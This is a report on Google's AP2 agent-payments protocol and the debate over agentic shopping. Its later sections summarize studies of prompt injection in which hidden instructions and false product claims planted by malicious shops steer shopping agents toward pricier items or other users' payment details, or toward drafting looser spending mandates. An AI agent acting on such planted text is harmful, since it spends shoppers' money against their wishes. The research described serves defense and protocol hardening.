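- The trusted surface is the screen that shows the shopper the terms and collects their approval.

The first four are roughly UCP's roles under different names. AP2 adds the trusted surface, the only role that a language model must not run. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible. Prompt injection means planting text in something an AI model reads so that the model follows the planter instead of its user. The protocol's designers therefore treat every AI model in the system as a potential attacker.

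If a manipulated AI model controlled the approval screen, it could show the shopper a $60 kettle while preparing a signature for a $600 phone. Fixed code is much harder to manipulate in this way. For the same reason, all the checks on a purchase must run in fixed code, even at a shop that uses an AI model to communicate with customers' agents.

The trusted surface can be a bank's app, a wallet, a browser, a phone's operating system, or a part of the agent's own app that no model controls. There are two ways to sign the shopper's approval. In one, the shopper has a digital credential from a bank or card network, and the wallet signs with the key attached to it. In the other, the company behind the agent signs with its own key and vouches that the shopper agreed. The second method needs no credential in advance, but every shop and payment company has to decide which agent companies it trusts.

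One company can have several or all of the five roles. If Google supplied the agent, the approval screen and, through Google Pay, the payment credential, its wallet would be checking its own agent. The shop and its payment processor would then be the main outside checks.

### What the mandates contain

AP2's signed records are called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay. The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network check it.

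Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has chosen a purchase, while a closed mandate authorizes one finished purchase.

| | Open | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkout mandate | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | One final order, as the shop signed it |
| Payment mandate | Limits such as a maximum amount, allowed payees and allowed cards | One amount, one payee and one card |

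Using two mandates also protects the shopper's privacy. The credential provider can see that $118 is going to a certain shop without seeing what was ordered. If the shopper has approved three shops, the agent can hide the names of the other two from the shop that gets the order.

### When the shopper approves the final purchase

AP2 calls this mode "human present". AP2 gives an example flow, which goes roughly like this:

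1. The shopper gives the agent a task, and the agent fills a cart at a shop.
2. The shop signs the final checkout, including the items and the total, and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent asks the credential provider for the shopper's payment options and selects one.
4. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. It puts the hash of the shop's signed checkout in both.
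5. The trusted surface shows the terms to the shopper, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. It then signs both mandates or has them signed.
6. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its current checkout and passes the token to its payment processor.
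8. The processor checks that the payment mandate and the checkout have the same hash, then takes the payment.
9. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

The hash ties both mandates to one order. If someone changed the quantity from one pair of shoes to two after the shopper approved the order, the new checkout would have a different hash and neither mandate would match it. A thief could not attach a stolen payment mandate to another order either.

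The shop's signature has to include a random element. Without one, a payment company could work out what was in the order by hashing likely checkouts until one matched the hash in the payment mandate.

According to the specification, a normal checkout can often do the same job when the shopper is there to approve the final order. Google's native checkout is an example.

### When the agent buys alone

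In the "human not present" mode, the shopper approves limits instead of a finished order:

1. The shopper describes the task, and the agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy.
2. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The trusted surface shows the limits to the shopper. Once the shopper approves, it signs the mandates or has them signed, and the shopper can leave.
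4. The agent finds a suitable offer and fills a cart, and the shop signs the final checkout.
5. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain the hash of the shop's checkout, and each also contains a hash that links it to its open mandate.
6. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the purchase against the payment limits and issues a token.
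7. The agent sends the token and the open and closed checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the order against the shopping limits.
8. The processor checks the links between the records and takes the payment. The receipts follow as before.

The shop and the payment companies therefore always receive closed mandates, but who signs them varies. When the agent signs, they accept its key only because the open mandate names it, and only for purchases within the limits.

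UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* explains how this fits into an order placed through UCP. Once the agent and the shop both declare support for the extension, neither can go back to an unprotected checkout in that session. The shop must sign each version of the checkout it sends and refuse any order without a checkout mandate. The payment mandate travels inside the payment token. These rules stop an attacker from bypassing the mandates by asking for an ordinary checkout.

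### Running shoes for up to $120

Suppose a shopper wants a particular model of running shoes in size 9. The shopper allows an agent to buy one pair from a shop called Northside Running, for up to $120, within the next seven days. The shop and the prices are invented.

The open checkout mandate lists the product number of the shoes in that size, a quantity of one, and Northside as the only shop. The open payment mandate lists Northside as the only payee and sets a maximum of 12000, since AP2 amounts here are in cents. Both expire after seven days.

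On the third day, the price of the shoes drops to $110. With $8 of tax, the total is $118, and the purchase goes through. The table compares this with a $124 checkout, in which the shop also charges $6 for shipping.

| Check | Who checks | $118 checkout | $124 checkout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment mandates have valid signatures and have not expired | Credential provider | Passes | Passes |
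| Northside is the payee | Credential provider | Passes | Passes |
| The total is no more than $120 | Credential provider | Passes | Fails |
| Checkout mandates have valid signatures and have not expired | Shop | Passes | Not reached |
| The order matches the checkout the shop signed | Shop | Passes | Not reached |
| The order is for one pair of the right shoes from Northside | Shop | Passes | Not reached |
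| The payment belongs to this checkout | Payment processor | Passes | Not reached |

The second checkout fails even though the shoes still cost $110, because the limit applies to the final amount. A shopper who meant "shoes under $120, plus shipping" would have to set a higher limit. The credential provider returns a receipt with an error and issues no token, so the agent cannot pay. A well-built agent would catch the problem earlier, since its own fixed code could check the total before signing.

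One of AP2's error codes ends the attempt. Another, used when the checker could not confirm a limit, allows the shop or the credential provider to bring the shopper back to approve the order in person. The specification is not entirely clear about which code a $124 total should produce.

The shop does not need to know about the $120 cap when it sets its price, and a shop that did know might raise its price to just under $120.

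Other orders would fail at the shop. A cart that also contained a pair of socks wouldn't match the list, because every item has to be something the shopper allowed. On the eighth day, even a $99 checkout would fail because the mandates would have expired.

Some wishes are harder to express as limits. Version 0.2 defines two kinds of limit for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates, and none covers a delivery date or a return policy. The documentation gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The price cap and the number of tickets are easy to express, but the agent would have to turn the desired location into a list of acceptable tickets, and their product numbers may not exist until the sale opens.

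Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a shop or payment company that does not recognize one must treat it as failed. If the request is too vague, a shop can also ask the shopper to come back and confirm. Either could prevent an agent from buying tickets the moment they go on sale.

### Stopping a second purchase

Northside's shoes might stay at $110 for the rest of the week, and the open mandate would still be valid after the first purchase. To prevent a duplicate purchase, AP2 forbids the agent from submitting another one under the same open mandate until it receives a signed receipt rejecting the first. If the first purchase succeeds, the agent stores the receipt and normally stops using the mandate.

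This rule applies to the shopping agent, the role AP2's designers trust least. The documentation therefore suggests that fixed code control the agent's signing key, and requires the agent's software to protect the receipts from the language model. The model could then request a second pair of shoes, but the code would not sign for it.

Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping purchases, but the specification does not require them to. Northside would probably notice two identical orders under one mandate. But if the shopper had allowed five shops, each shop would see only its own order, and only the payment companies could spot the duplicate. Requiring the credential provider to count the purchases made under each mandate would be safer.

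A shopper can use a payment mandate to allow repeat purchases, for example once a month, up to 12 times, with a total budget of $1,000. The party checking the mandate then needs a record of every earlier payment.

The specification also gives little guidance on cancelling a mandate after a change of mind. It recommends that agents let shoppers manage their active mandates, but it does not describe how someone who finds the shoes elsewhere on the second day can cancel a mandate with the credential provider. The main protection is a short time limit. AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to do the job, and the mandates in its sample last one hour. But the expiry date is optional, so a mandate could have no time limit.

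### What the record can show in a dispute

Suppose the shopper receives red shoes and complains that they should have been blue. An investigator rechecks the signatures and limits, then recalculates the hash of the shop's signed checkout and confirms that both mandates contain it. Each receipt should also contain the hash of the closed mandate it refers to. If everything matches, the records are evidence of what the shopper and each company saw.

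If the open mandate allowed both colors, the agent stayed within its limits. If it allowed only blue and the signed checkout was for red, the shop should have rejected the order. If the signed checkout was for blue, the shop probably sent the wrong box. The mandates do not record what was in the box, so the investigator would need a photo or the shop's packing records.

The records also leave out the conversation. AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the shopper wants before it writes the mandates. If the shopper asked for a women's size 9, but the agent wrote down a men's size 9 and the shopper approved the purchase without noticing, the record would show a valid approval for the men's shoes.

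The strength of the evidence also depends on who signed. A signature from the shopper's wallet, made with a credential from the bank, is fairly direct evidence of approval. When the agent's company signs instead, the record proves that the company vouched for the shopper's approval. An investigator would then have to trust the company's approval screen or ask the company for its logs.

The evidence may be hard to collect. The payment companies hold the payment mandate, while the shop and the agent hold the checkout mandate, which has the details of the shoes. AP2 does not yet give a bank an automatic way to request the checkout mandate. The specification also does not set how long anyone must keep these records or how a dispute should proceed, and it leaves card networks and others to decide who pays.

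### From version 0.1 to the FIDO Alliance

Version 0.1, from September 2025, had three types of mandate. An intent mandate recorded what the shopper wanted an agent to buy later, a cart mandate recorded approval of a particular cart, and a payment mandate recorded the agent's role for the card network and the bank. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes that version as focused mainly on purchases with the shopper present.

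Version 0.2, released in April 2026, introduced the two types described above. The open checkout mandate now does roughly what the intent mandate did, and the closed one replaces the cart mandate. The payment mandate gained an open form, so payment companies can check a purchase against the shopper's limits themselves. The new version also added protection against replay, in which someone reuses an old approval for a new purchase.

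Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which announced on 28 April that it would develop standards for how agents prove their identity and pay (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Mastercard contributed a second project, Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, said that AP2 covers how a shopper's permission is set and passed on, while Verifiable Intent covers how others can verify it. Verifiable Intent is designed to work with AP2 but does not depend on it.

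Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the agent payments group, according to the FIDO Alliance, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the agent identity group. Google therefore still has influence but no longer controls the standard alone. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls the two contributions a foundation for the payments group to evaluate and develop further, so the final standard may differ from version 0.2.

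The work was still at an early stage in the autumn. On 18 September, Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the tasks ahead included setting clear limits on agents and providing a way to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. No finished FIDO standard for agent payments is known as of early December.

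Card companies are also working on the problem through EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards. It has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October. Shops, banks and card networks do not routinely share this information today. Without it, a shopper's bank might see only an ordinary $118 charge, even if the credential provider had checked the mandate.

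### Where AP2 is in use

AP2 had little known use until November, although many partners had backed it since its launch. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment, so they built their own system to test attacks on the protocol. A tracker from Lumar, a company that sells website analysis tools, listed early pilots in late July but no verified live use by an outside company.

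Gemini's Tasks feature gained AP2 purchases in November, but it is unclear how much of the protocol it uses. Tasks buys through shops' ordinary websites, which do not sign their checkouts or check mandates. Unless a shop has added AP2 itself, Google can probably use only the payment side of the protocol, where the credential provider and the card network check what the shopper allowed. Gemini also asks the shopper for approval before it buys, so Tasks may not need open mandates.

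Universal Cart's current checkout does not need AP2, because the shopper presses the final button. According to the documentation, AP2 is expected to become critical "in the near future", when people start to leave whole purchases to agents.

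## What supporters, critics, holdout retailers and doubters argue

Google and its partners think open protocols make it safe and useful for people to leave whole purchases to agents. Consumer advocates and some lawmakers do not trust a company that earns its money from advertising to shop for people. Several retailers keep outside agents off their websites, and some analysts doubt that many people want an agent to buy things for them.

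Some companies belong to more than one group. Walmart helped develop UCP, but it is also trying to keep its customers. When a shopper picks a Walmart item in Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

### Google and its partners

When Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced UCP on 11 January 2026, Pichai predicted that AI agents would soon be "a big part of how we shop", as PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate* reported. The argument for the two protocols starts from that prediction:

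1. Agents will do much of people's shopping, and an agent needs some way to exchange orders with each shop.
2. Custom connections between every agent and every shop cost too much, and a shared standard makes them unnecessary.
3. A shop that adopts the standard is still the seller and keeps its customers.
4. Signed limits prevent an agent from buying anything the shopper has not allowed.

If all of this is true, shops gain sales at little cost, and shoppers can safely leave an agent to buy for them.

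Handa and Gupta called the cost of custom connections an "N x N integration bottleneck" and argued that it slows the whole industry. Small shops probably have the most to gain from removing it. A retailer the size of Target could afford to build several connections, but a small shop might manage only one and would sensibly choose the agent with the most users. Without a common standard, the biggest agent company would tend to get bigger. Handa and Gupta presented UCP as neutral between vendors.

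Google repeated its promise that shops would remain the seller in *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), published the day after I/O. In its introductory guide to UCP, Google goes further, promising shops "full control" over their customer relationships and data, access to people who are ready to buy, and fewer abandoned carts.

Google said in May that when an agent makes unattended purchases, mandates "ensure the agent is always acting on your behalf". According to the summary accompanying Future Commerce's *LIVE @ Google I/O* (2026), an interview with Ganapathy, mandates make purchases accountable to the shopper's intent.

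A promise to act on a shopper's behalf is much stronger than a promise to stay within the shopper's limits, because an agent could respect a price limit and still choose a poor pair of shoes. Supporters don't need to defend the stronger promise and could argue only that the price limit caps how much the shopper can lose, much as a gift card does.

More than 20 companies endorsed UCP at its launch. Some, such as Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, earn fees when people pay. Shopify, which developed the protocol with Google, sells software to shops and benefits from their sales wherever those sales begin. Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Shopify has also welcomed Muse, a Meta AI assistant that can shop and check out for its user.

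Shops that take part do not necessarily agree with the argument. Neely (2026) wrote in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* that Google had automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in agent checkout, so some of them may never have thought about it.

### Consumer advocates and lawmakers

Lindsay Owens, who runs the consumer economics think tank Groundwork Collaborative, objected to UCP almost as soon as Google announced it. The protocol's public roadmap included "cross-sell and upsell modules". Upselling means persuading a customer to buy something more expensive. Owens described the personalized kind as "analyzing your chat data and using it to overcharge you", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can’t Raise Prices*.

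Elizabeth Warren, a US senator, took up the complaint. In a letter to Pichai on 3 February, Warren (2026) asked 12 questions about what data Google would use, how it would choose which products to show, and how shoppers could opt out. The critics' case is broader than overcharging:

1. An agent that shops for someone has to choose between products, and the shopper sees little of how it chose.
2. Google earns money from advertisers, who want the agent to choose their products.
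3. Google also has the shopper's searches, chats, mail and payment cards, so it is in a good position to know what would persuade that person.
4. The law does not clearly require Google to put the shopper's interests first.

Critics conclude that shoppers can't rely on Google's shopping agent unless someone removes the conflict of interest or holds Google accountable for it.

Warren warned that Google could use health or financial details people had shared in Search or Gemini to persuade them to spend more, or to buy from one of its partners instead of a competitor. She also asked whether the "user context" behind recommendations would include private messages such as email, and whether Gemini would disclose when an advertising incentive influenced a suggestion.

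Warren also quoted Google Cloud, which sells AI services to businesses, telling retailers that its agent would "independently plan, reason, and act" on their behalf. Google could then supply the software for both the buyer and the seller, a dual role that a real estate agent would normally have to disclose to them.

Google rejected the accusation of overcharging. It said that shops may not show higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that upselling only means showing people premium options. This reply is about the price of a given product, but an agent can also cost a shopper money by recommending a more expensive one. If someone would have been happy with a $60 kettle but buys the $90 one an agent recommends, they pay $30 more, even if each kettle costs the same on Google as on the shop's own site.

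The $90 kettle may be worth the money, but shoppers may think the agent suggesting it works for them. When sales assistants make suggestions like this, as they do every day, shoppers know the assistant works for the shop. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* similarly warns that agents get "more data, more trust, more access, and even less responsibility".

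The critics propose different remedies. Warren mainly wanted disclosure, choices for users and internal audits. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reported in June that Mark Warner, another US senator, wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents behave like fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Companies might find it hard to meet a strict duty like this while selling any influence over what their agents recommend.

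AI companies could object that their models are too opaque for anyone to guarantee that an agent acts in good faith. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece from The Capitol Forum, argues that this would be a reason not to release the agents rather than a reason to leave them unregulated.

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, has focused more on how agents are designed. In *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, it asked whether agents would serve people or become "sophisticated sales funnels". In *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*, it proposes an agent that puts the user's interests first and resists hidden payments from sellers. It is also investing in research on such agents. If they worked well, shoppers could avoid Google's conflict of interest by using another company's agent, and UCP might make that easier by giving every agent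 the same way to place orders.

### Retailers that keep agents out

In October 2026, Williams-Sonoma, which also owns Pottery Barn, barred customers from letting AI agents shop on its websites without its written permission. Its new terms let it block an agent even where a customer has "purported to authorize such access", KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reported. Terms of service have become more important to retailers since August, when a federal appeals court made it harder for them to use anti-hacking law against shopping agents.

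Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

Security is a reasonable concern when unfamiliar software signs in to a customer's account. But journalists and analysts also see a commercial motive, and they have spelled it out more fully than the retailers have. Williams-Sonoma did not answer KQED's request for comment before publication. The commercial argument goes roughly like this:

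1. A visit to a retailer's website is worth more than the sale alone. The retailer learns what the person looked at, sells advertising on its pages and suggests extra items.
2. When an outside agent does the shopping, the person may never see those pages, and the agent's owner learns what the person wanted.
3. The agent's owner can show rival offers until the last moment, and may later charge the retailer for access to its own customers.
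4. Most customers who cannot send an agent will come to the website themselves.

The retailer therefore does better to keep agents out, or to admit them only on its own terms.

Advertising is a large part of this. Marketplace's *AI shopping agents are shifting the retail advertising landscape* (27 November 2026) pointed out that retailers earn much bigger margins on advertising than on goods. Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, told Marketplace that agents make it harder for brands and retailers to influence what people choose. Katherine Black, a retail consultant at Kearney, thought advertisers might instead bid to have an agent include their products. Some of the advertising money could then go to the agent's owner instead of the retailer.

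Google responds that retailers remain the merchant of record, but the two sides seem to mean different things by a customer relationship. For Google, it covers the order, the buyer's details, and any support or returns. Retailers also care about the time before the order, when a shopper is comparing products and still open to suggestions, and that part would move to Google. According to Practical Ecommerce's *Checkout Tactics*, retailers still fulfill orders and collect payment, but the sale no longer starts with them, and the cart may show shoppers competing products. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons* that retailers also cannot see the carts shoppers save with Google.

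Cart transfer gives shops part of what they want because the shopper checks out on the shop's own site. TechRepublic's *AI Shopping Traffic Raises Retail Customer Data Concerns* (2026) reported in August that many brands prefer this because they keep the resulting customer data. Retailers can also set different rules for different sales routes. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout, according to PYMNTS. QVC, the shopping channel, lets agents complete purchases.

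The holdout retailers' argument may be weakest in assuming that customers will still come if agents are blocked. As an invented example, suppose a retailer earns $7 from a typical order on its own site, including advertising and extra items, but only $4 when an agent places the order. If 100 shoppers want to send an agent, admitting the agents earns the retailer $400. Blocking them earns $7 for each shopper who orders on the site instead, so blocking earns more only if at least 58 of the 100 do.

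Amazon might expect that many to come. A small shop with close competitors probably could not, which may be why retailers with similar worries make different decisions. When websites blocked Muse, Meta responded, in Neely's summary, that a business that turns away an agent also turns away the customer using it.

Blocking agents looks better over a longer period. If regular customers got used to sending agents, the retailer would lose $3 on each order that it would have received anyway. It might also struggle to block agents later, once customers expected to use them.

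Neely suggested that some of the blocking could be a negotiating position, citing Yelp, which admits agents that pay for its data licensing program. The Next Web had made a similar point about Universal Cart in May, expecting retailers' attitudes to depend on how much traffic Google sent them and at what cost.

### People who doubt the demand

Retailers may be defending themselves against something that few shoppers want. Andrew Lipsman, an independent commerce analyst, told Marketplace that most shoppers are not yet willing to let bots spend their money. Lipsman said that they use AI to discover products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director at the agency PB&J, accepted that agents can solve shopping, "but it's not really a problem to be solved". Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, quoted this remark on 3 December.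 The doubters' reasoning is as follows:

1. Finding the right product at a good price takes effort, and AI helps with it.
2. Once someone has chosen, paying takes only a few moments, so an agent that pays saves them little.
3. Many people enjoy shopping, and many do not trust software with their money.

On this view, AI will change how people choose products far more than it changes who presses the button.

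Lipsman and MacDonald did not make the point about payment explicitly, but the argument is much weaker without it. The point holds for a kettle bought with a saved card, but less so for concert tickets that sell out in minutes or groceries that someone reorders every week. The doubters could be right about most shopping but wrong about purchases like these.

Their argument also combines two kinds of reluctance, one of which is some shoppers' distrust of agents. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that most consumers do not trust AI to spend their money. The research firm Forrester treats trust as the main obstacle. Its *Agentic Commerce’s Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust* called autonomous shopping agents "far from reality today" and argued that the existence of protocols does not determine the pace of adoption. Distrust could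 fade as people gain experience, and AP2's spending limits might help.

Other shoppers like to shop, though more for clothes than for printer ink. Better security would not answer MacDonald's objection, because even an agent that never made a mistake would take over something people enjoy.

Supporters say it is too early to judge. Brian Stempeck, a cofounder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth of agent purchases "definitely disappointing" after the Black Friday weekend. Ernie Tedeschi, head of economic research at Stripe, answered that this was "a three-month-old technology" and that people who used it seemed to be coming back. Stripe processes payments for agents, so it has an interest in their success.

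The doubters question the next step after today's Universal Cart, in which an agent buys while its user is away. Their position is compatible with the cart as it works now, since the shopper still presses the button to buy.

If the doubters are right, retailers have less reason to worry. Lipsman expects shoppers who have done their research with AI to arrive at a retailer's site ready to buy, which would make each visit more valuable. Consumer advocates would still have reason to worry, because an agent can favor an advertiser when it recommends a product, even if shoppers complete the purchase themselves.

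### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much privacy a person should give up for convenience. Others depend on questions of fact:

- Does a signed mandate keep an agent to what the shopper wanted, or only to the limits the shopper approved?
- Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing?
- How does Google sell advertising where its AI helps people shop, and can shoppers tell?
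- How well do agents choose products, and how easily can sellers influence them?
- Do companies use shopping data to charge people different prices?
- How many people want an agent to buy for them, as well as help them choose?
- Do Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft give shops and shoppers better terms than Google does?
- Does an open standard limit Google's power over shopping, or extend it?

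## Whether signed permission keeps an agent to the shopper's wishes

Google promised in May that mandates would keep an agent "always acting on your behalf". An older AP2 document, *Privacy and Security*, says the user must always be "the ultimate authority". The protocol's current security guidance, *Security and Privacy Considerations*, promises much less. It accepts that prompt injection may lead an agent to pick a malicious product or make a poor purchase, and argues only that the mandate's limits keep the worst case "strictly bounded".

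Security researchers' tests contradict the first promise. The second holds up better, provided that someone sets tight limits and the software applies them correctly.

A signature protects an order only from changes made after signing. Before signing, the agent reads product pages, results from software tools and messages from shops' agents, and an attacker may have written any of them. If that text changes what the agent decides to buy, the agent puts the wrong purchase in the mandate, and the signature checks still pass.

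### An early test on basketball shoes

In January, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published the first known attacks of this kind on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a working shopping system on version 0.1 of the protocol, with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave it the same request for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial. The system ranked suitable shoes first in 10 trials without an attack, but it ranked the attacker's product first in all 10 trials with instructions hidden in a product description. That ranking plainly contradicted the shopper's wishes in six of the attack trials. In the other four, the product partly fit the request, so the effect of the attack is less clear.

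The team also posed as a malicious user trying to get another customer's payment details. The attack worked in 2 of 10 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. The weakness is partly an ordinary access problem, since a wallet that checks whose account it is opening would block the request even if the agent were tricked.

The study used one model and one shopping request and measured rankings instead of finished purchases. A shopper would still have seen the cart before paying.

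### False facts and hidden instructions

A larger study followed in September. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran AP2's own version 0.2 sample software without changing it and added text from a malicious shop. They tried three kinds of manipulation:

- Instructions to look up another person's payment method worked in 45 of 50 trials, or 90%.
- Instructions to alter the cart worked in 28 of 50, or 56%.
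- False statements of fact that favored a more expensive product worked in 66 of 90, or 73%.

The first two results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model, and the third is for its successor. The researchers had reworded the instructions twice to make them more effective. The first wording succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time, so the higher rates apply to an attacker who keeps revising the wording.

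False facts are the hardest of the three to defend against. A model can learn to ignore commands in a product description, but it has to use facts from the description to shop at all. Across 17 Google models, the false statements succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time, and paying for a stronger model did not reliably help. They succeeded 62% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 41% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude often checked the claim with the shop or suggested a third product. The weakness is therefore in the language models, and at least one developer has largely trained it away. The Gemini models named in the results are versions 2.5 to 3.5, so newer ones would need to be tested.

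Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the strongest false statement in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it fetched a web page containing the same statement. Weaker versions succeeded in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, and a page without a false statement never changed the recommendation. On the premium model, the attack worked in 11 of 13 trials.

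Of the published results, these come closest to a product that ordinary people use. Google's assistant evidently has some defense, but it did not extend to fetched pages, where a shopping agent normally gets its information. In this test, the assistant only recommended products and did not buy anything under a mandate.

### When the agent drafts the wrong limits

Limits can contain a bad choice only if the limits are right, and in AP2 the agent drafts them. In August, Aviv and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the test system they had built. A shopper asked for one camera for no more than $50. Material from a malicious shop led the agent to draft a mandate for up to $80, with no restriction on who could receive the money. The approval screen presented both changes as room for checkout costs, and the shopper agreed. The shop then charged $80 for the camera, and every signature was valid.

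The attack depended on an earlier mistake by the agent's operator, who had loosened the instructions of a second AI agent that was supposed to compare the mandate with the shopper's request. The proposed remedy is for fixed code to reject any maximum above the shopper's limit, and for the approval screen to show the exact maximum. The code check probably requires the shopper to type the $50 into a form, because a language model would first have to interpret a limit mentioned in conversation.

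The camera purchase was one of five demonstrations. The others exploited confusion over which program was calling a shared tool, a payment company that mixed up its clients' records, a fallback to the weaker version 0.1, and false fraud-risk data. Most of these problems depend on how a company builds its system, and AP2 leaves much of that unspecified.

The demonstrations covered the eight threats that Aviv and colleagues rated High, out of 48 in their catalog. Each score is the average of a standard severity rating and a rating of how much AI agents add to the danger, reduced by 3% because the attacks were demonstrations rather than real incidents. Planted text that reaches the agent before signing was rated 8.3 and 6.5, for a final score of 7.2, just above the 7.0 cutoff for High. Eight outside experts later rated 25 of the threats and agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120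 ratings.

The ratings therefore seem reproducible, but they measure how bad an attack could be in a system without safeguards, not how often one would happen.

### Flaws in the code and the specification

Some weaknesses have nothing to do with what a language model believes. In July, Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, examined AP2 and two other systems and listed 14 weaknesses in AP2 version 0.2:

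| Where the weakness is | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python sample code only | 3 | The shop's tools do not check who is calling them |
| Both the Python and Go samples, or code they share | 8 | Two simultaneous requests can spend one payment token twice |
| The specification | 3 | Nothing ties an email address to the person who is logged in |

All 14 findings come from analyzing the code, and Louck confirmed only one against a running sample. A separate experiment imitated the sample's token storage. Double spending never happened when one process handled requests, but with two processes it happened in 30% to 57% of trials under ordinary variations in timing.

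These flaws matter because developers often copy sample code, but a company can fix them in its own service without waiting for a new version of AP2. Flaws in the specification affect everyone who follows it. Louck put three flaws in this group, and one is debatable. The paper says limits on who may be paid are not enforced, but AP2 requires the credential provider to check every limit in an open payment mandate. The flaw is probably that a mandate does not have to contain such a limit.

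Louck also built a defensive program that sits between agents and the services they call. It stopped the double spending and two of the access flaws, and let through all 10,000 legitimate test requests. But six of the 14 weaknesses are in places it cannot reach, such as a server's internal logs. Google's reward program for flaws in open-source software declined the AP2 reports as "OT2/OT3 tier". That label does not show whether Google thought the reports were wrong or just unimportant.

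In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked AP2 and three other protocols with Tamarin, a program that searches for any permitted sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. For AP2, they reproduced seven known problems and found 10 new ones, two of which they confirmed in AP2's software library. The library could mistake a different seller for the approved one if their records lacked a stable identifier, and it let developers leave out the check that ties a payment to the final order.

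Both flaws weaken the promise that the worst case is bounded, because a limit on who gets paid works only as well as the software can tell sellers apart. Jiang and colleagues caution that their findings are not proven vulnerabilities in live services, where another component might catch the error.

The specification also has a smaller fault. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, version 0.2 gives two different rules for making a shop's signature unpredictable, and a correction is under discussion. Editing the specification can fix this kind of flaw, but it can't prevent a false product description from misleading a language model.

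### What tighter limits prevent

Version 0.2's protections against stolen and reused mandates made some attacks much harder. *ActWithin* (November 2026), a paper on agents that make many payments in a batch, acknowledges that its repeated-payment scenario does not arise if fixed code protects the signing key, which AP2's guidance suggests doing. The paper did not test this on AP2.

Louck and colleagues tested two simple limits, a list of approved payees and a maximum amount, by running successful manipulations collected from 27 models through AP2's own checking code.

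| Effect of the planted text | Cases | What the limits did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment goes to a different seller | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
| The price rises above the listed price | 534 | A maximum at the listed price stopped all of them |
| The cart gains an extra item but the total stays the same | 597 | The maximum stopped none of them |
| The agent picks a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous one did not |

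AP2 also allows a list of acceptable products, which should catch most of the extra items. In the earlier example of one model of running shoes from one shop, planted text could hardly change the purchase, and the shopper could lose no more than the $120 limit.

A shopper who asks for "good running shoes under $120" has far less protection. The agent has to choose the shoes, and a false statement could lead it to pick a $115 pair instead of a $90 pair without breaking any limit. Mandates therefore work best for people who have already decided what to buy, although choosing is a large part of what an agent is supposed to do.

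The signed permission also has to include the limits. AP2's sample agent for unattended purchases sets a payee list and a maximum, but the sample for purchases with the shopper present sets neither. This omission is less serious because the shopper approves the finished cart in that mode.

### Checking the decision as well as the purchase

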